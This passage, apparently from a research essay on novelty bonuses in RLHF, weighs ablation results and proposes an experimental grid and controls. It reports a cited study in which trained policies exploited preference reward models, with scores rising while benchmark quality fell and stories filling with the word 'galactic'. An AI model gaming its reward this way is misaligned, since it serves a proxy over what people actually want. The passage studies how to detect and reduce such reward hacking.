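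In the last row, changing only the order of the criteria moved the win rate on Creative Writing Bench across a range of more than 20 points, so much of the drop to 48.9% may be due to chance. The FictionBench result is well below all the runs without a bonus, but an evaluation on that benchmark uses only 40 pairs of stories. The ablation gives reason to doubt that a weight of 0.1 is harmless, but with only one non-zero weight, it can't show whether a smaller one would have helped.

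### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the bonus weight, the KL coefficient and the supply of new comparisons together while an independent judge scores the answers.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies on preference scores for counselling and creative writing and tested them repeatedly on outside benchmarks. The preference score kept rising, but the counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A novelty bonus might prevent this kind of collapse, but Baldo and colleagues penalised specific habits instead. They also found that retraining the preference model on those habits did not stop the exploitation. For image generators, *GARDO*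 (2025) combined a diversity term with a single proxy reward and also checked the results on measures not used in training.

A suitable grid could have these settings:

- Five bonus weights: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. The unit would be the standard deviation of preference scores among the reference policy's answers to one prompt, and a fixed set of answer pairs would keep it the same after each retraining.
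- Three KL coefficients, chosen so that policies without a bonus end up about 10, 50 and 200 nats from the reference policy.
- Three labelling schedules with 8,000 comparisons each: all before training, in four batches, or in sixteen. Keeping the total equal separates the effect of fresh labels from that of extra labels.

This makes 45 combinations, or 135 runs with three random seeds each. Small models would be enough, since the aim is to find the shape of the relationship. A large gold model could supply the comparisons, as in the over-optimisation experiments. A second judge from a different model family and a sample of human ratings could reveal the gold model's biases.

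The judges should score single answers throughout training, without first selecting the best by preference score. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point change from a 50% win rate requires about 4,900 independent comparisons. With 50 comparisons, as in the GPT-4 test of CD-RLHF, the change would have to be about 20 points to be detected as reliably. Researchers should also compare results at equal KL divergence, not only at equal β.

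If true value peaked at a positive λ even when all the labels were collected in advance, the bonus would be keeping the policy from exploiting the preference model. If the peak appeared only with frequent labelling, the benefit would come from better comparisons. To check this, each run should end by using the final preference model to train a fresh policy without a bonus. If the fresh policy did better than the one that explored, the bonus would belong in data collection and not in the final policy's reward.

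Another control would shuffle the novelty bonuses at random among the answers to each prompt. The shuffled bonuses would have the same average and spread as the real ones but carry no information about novelty. If they helped just as much, the improvement would come from adding noise to the reward, and there would be no point in developing a better measure of novelty.
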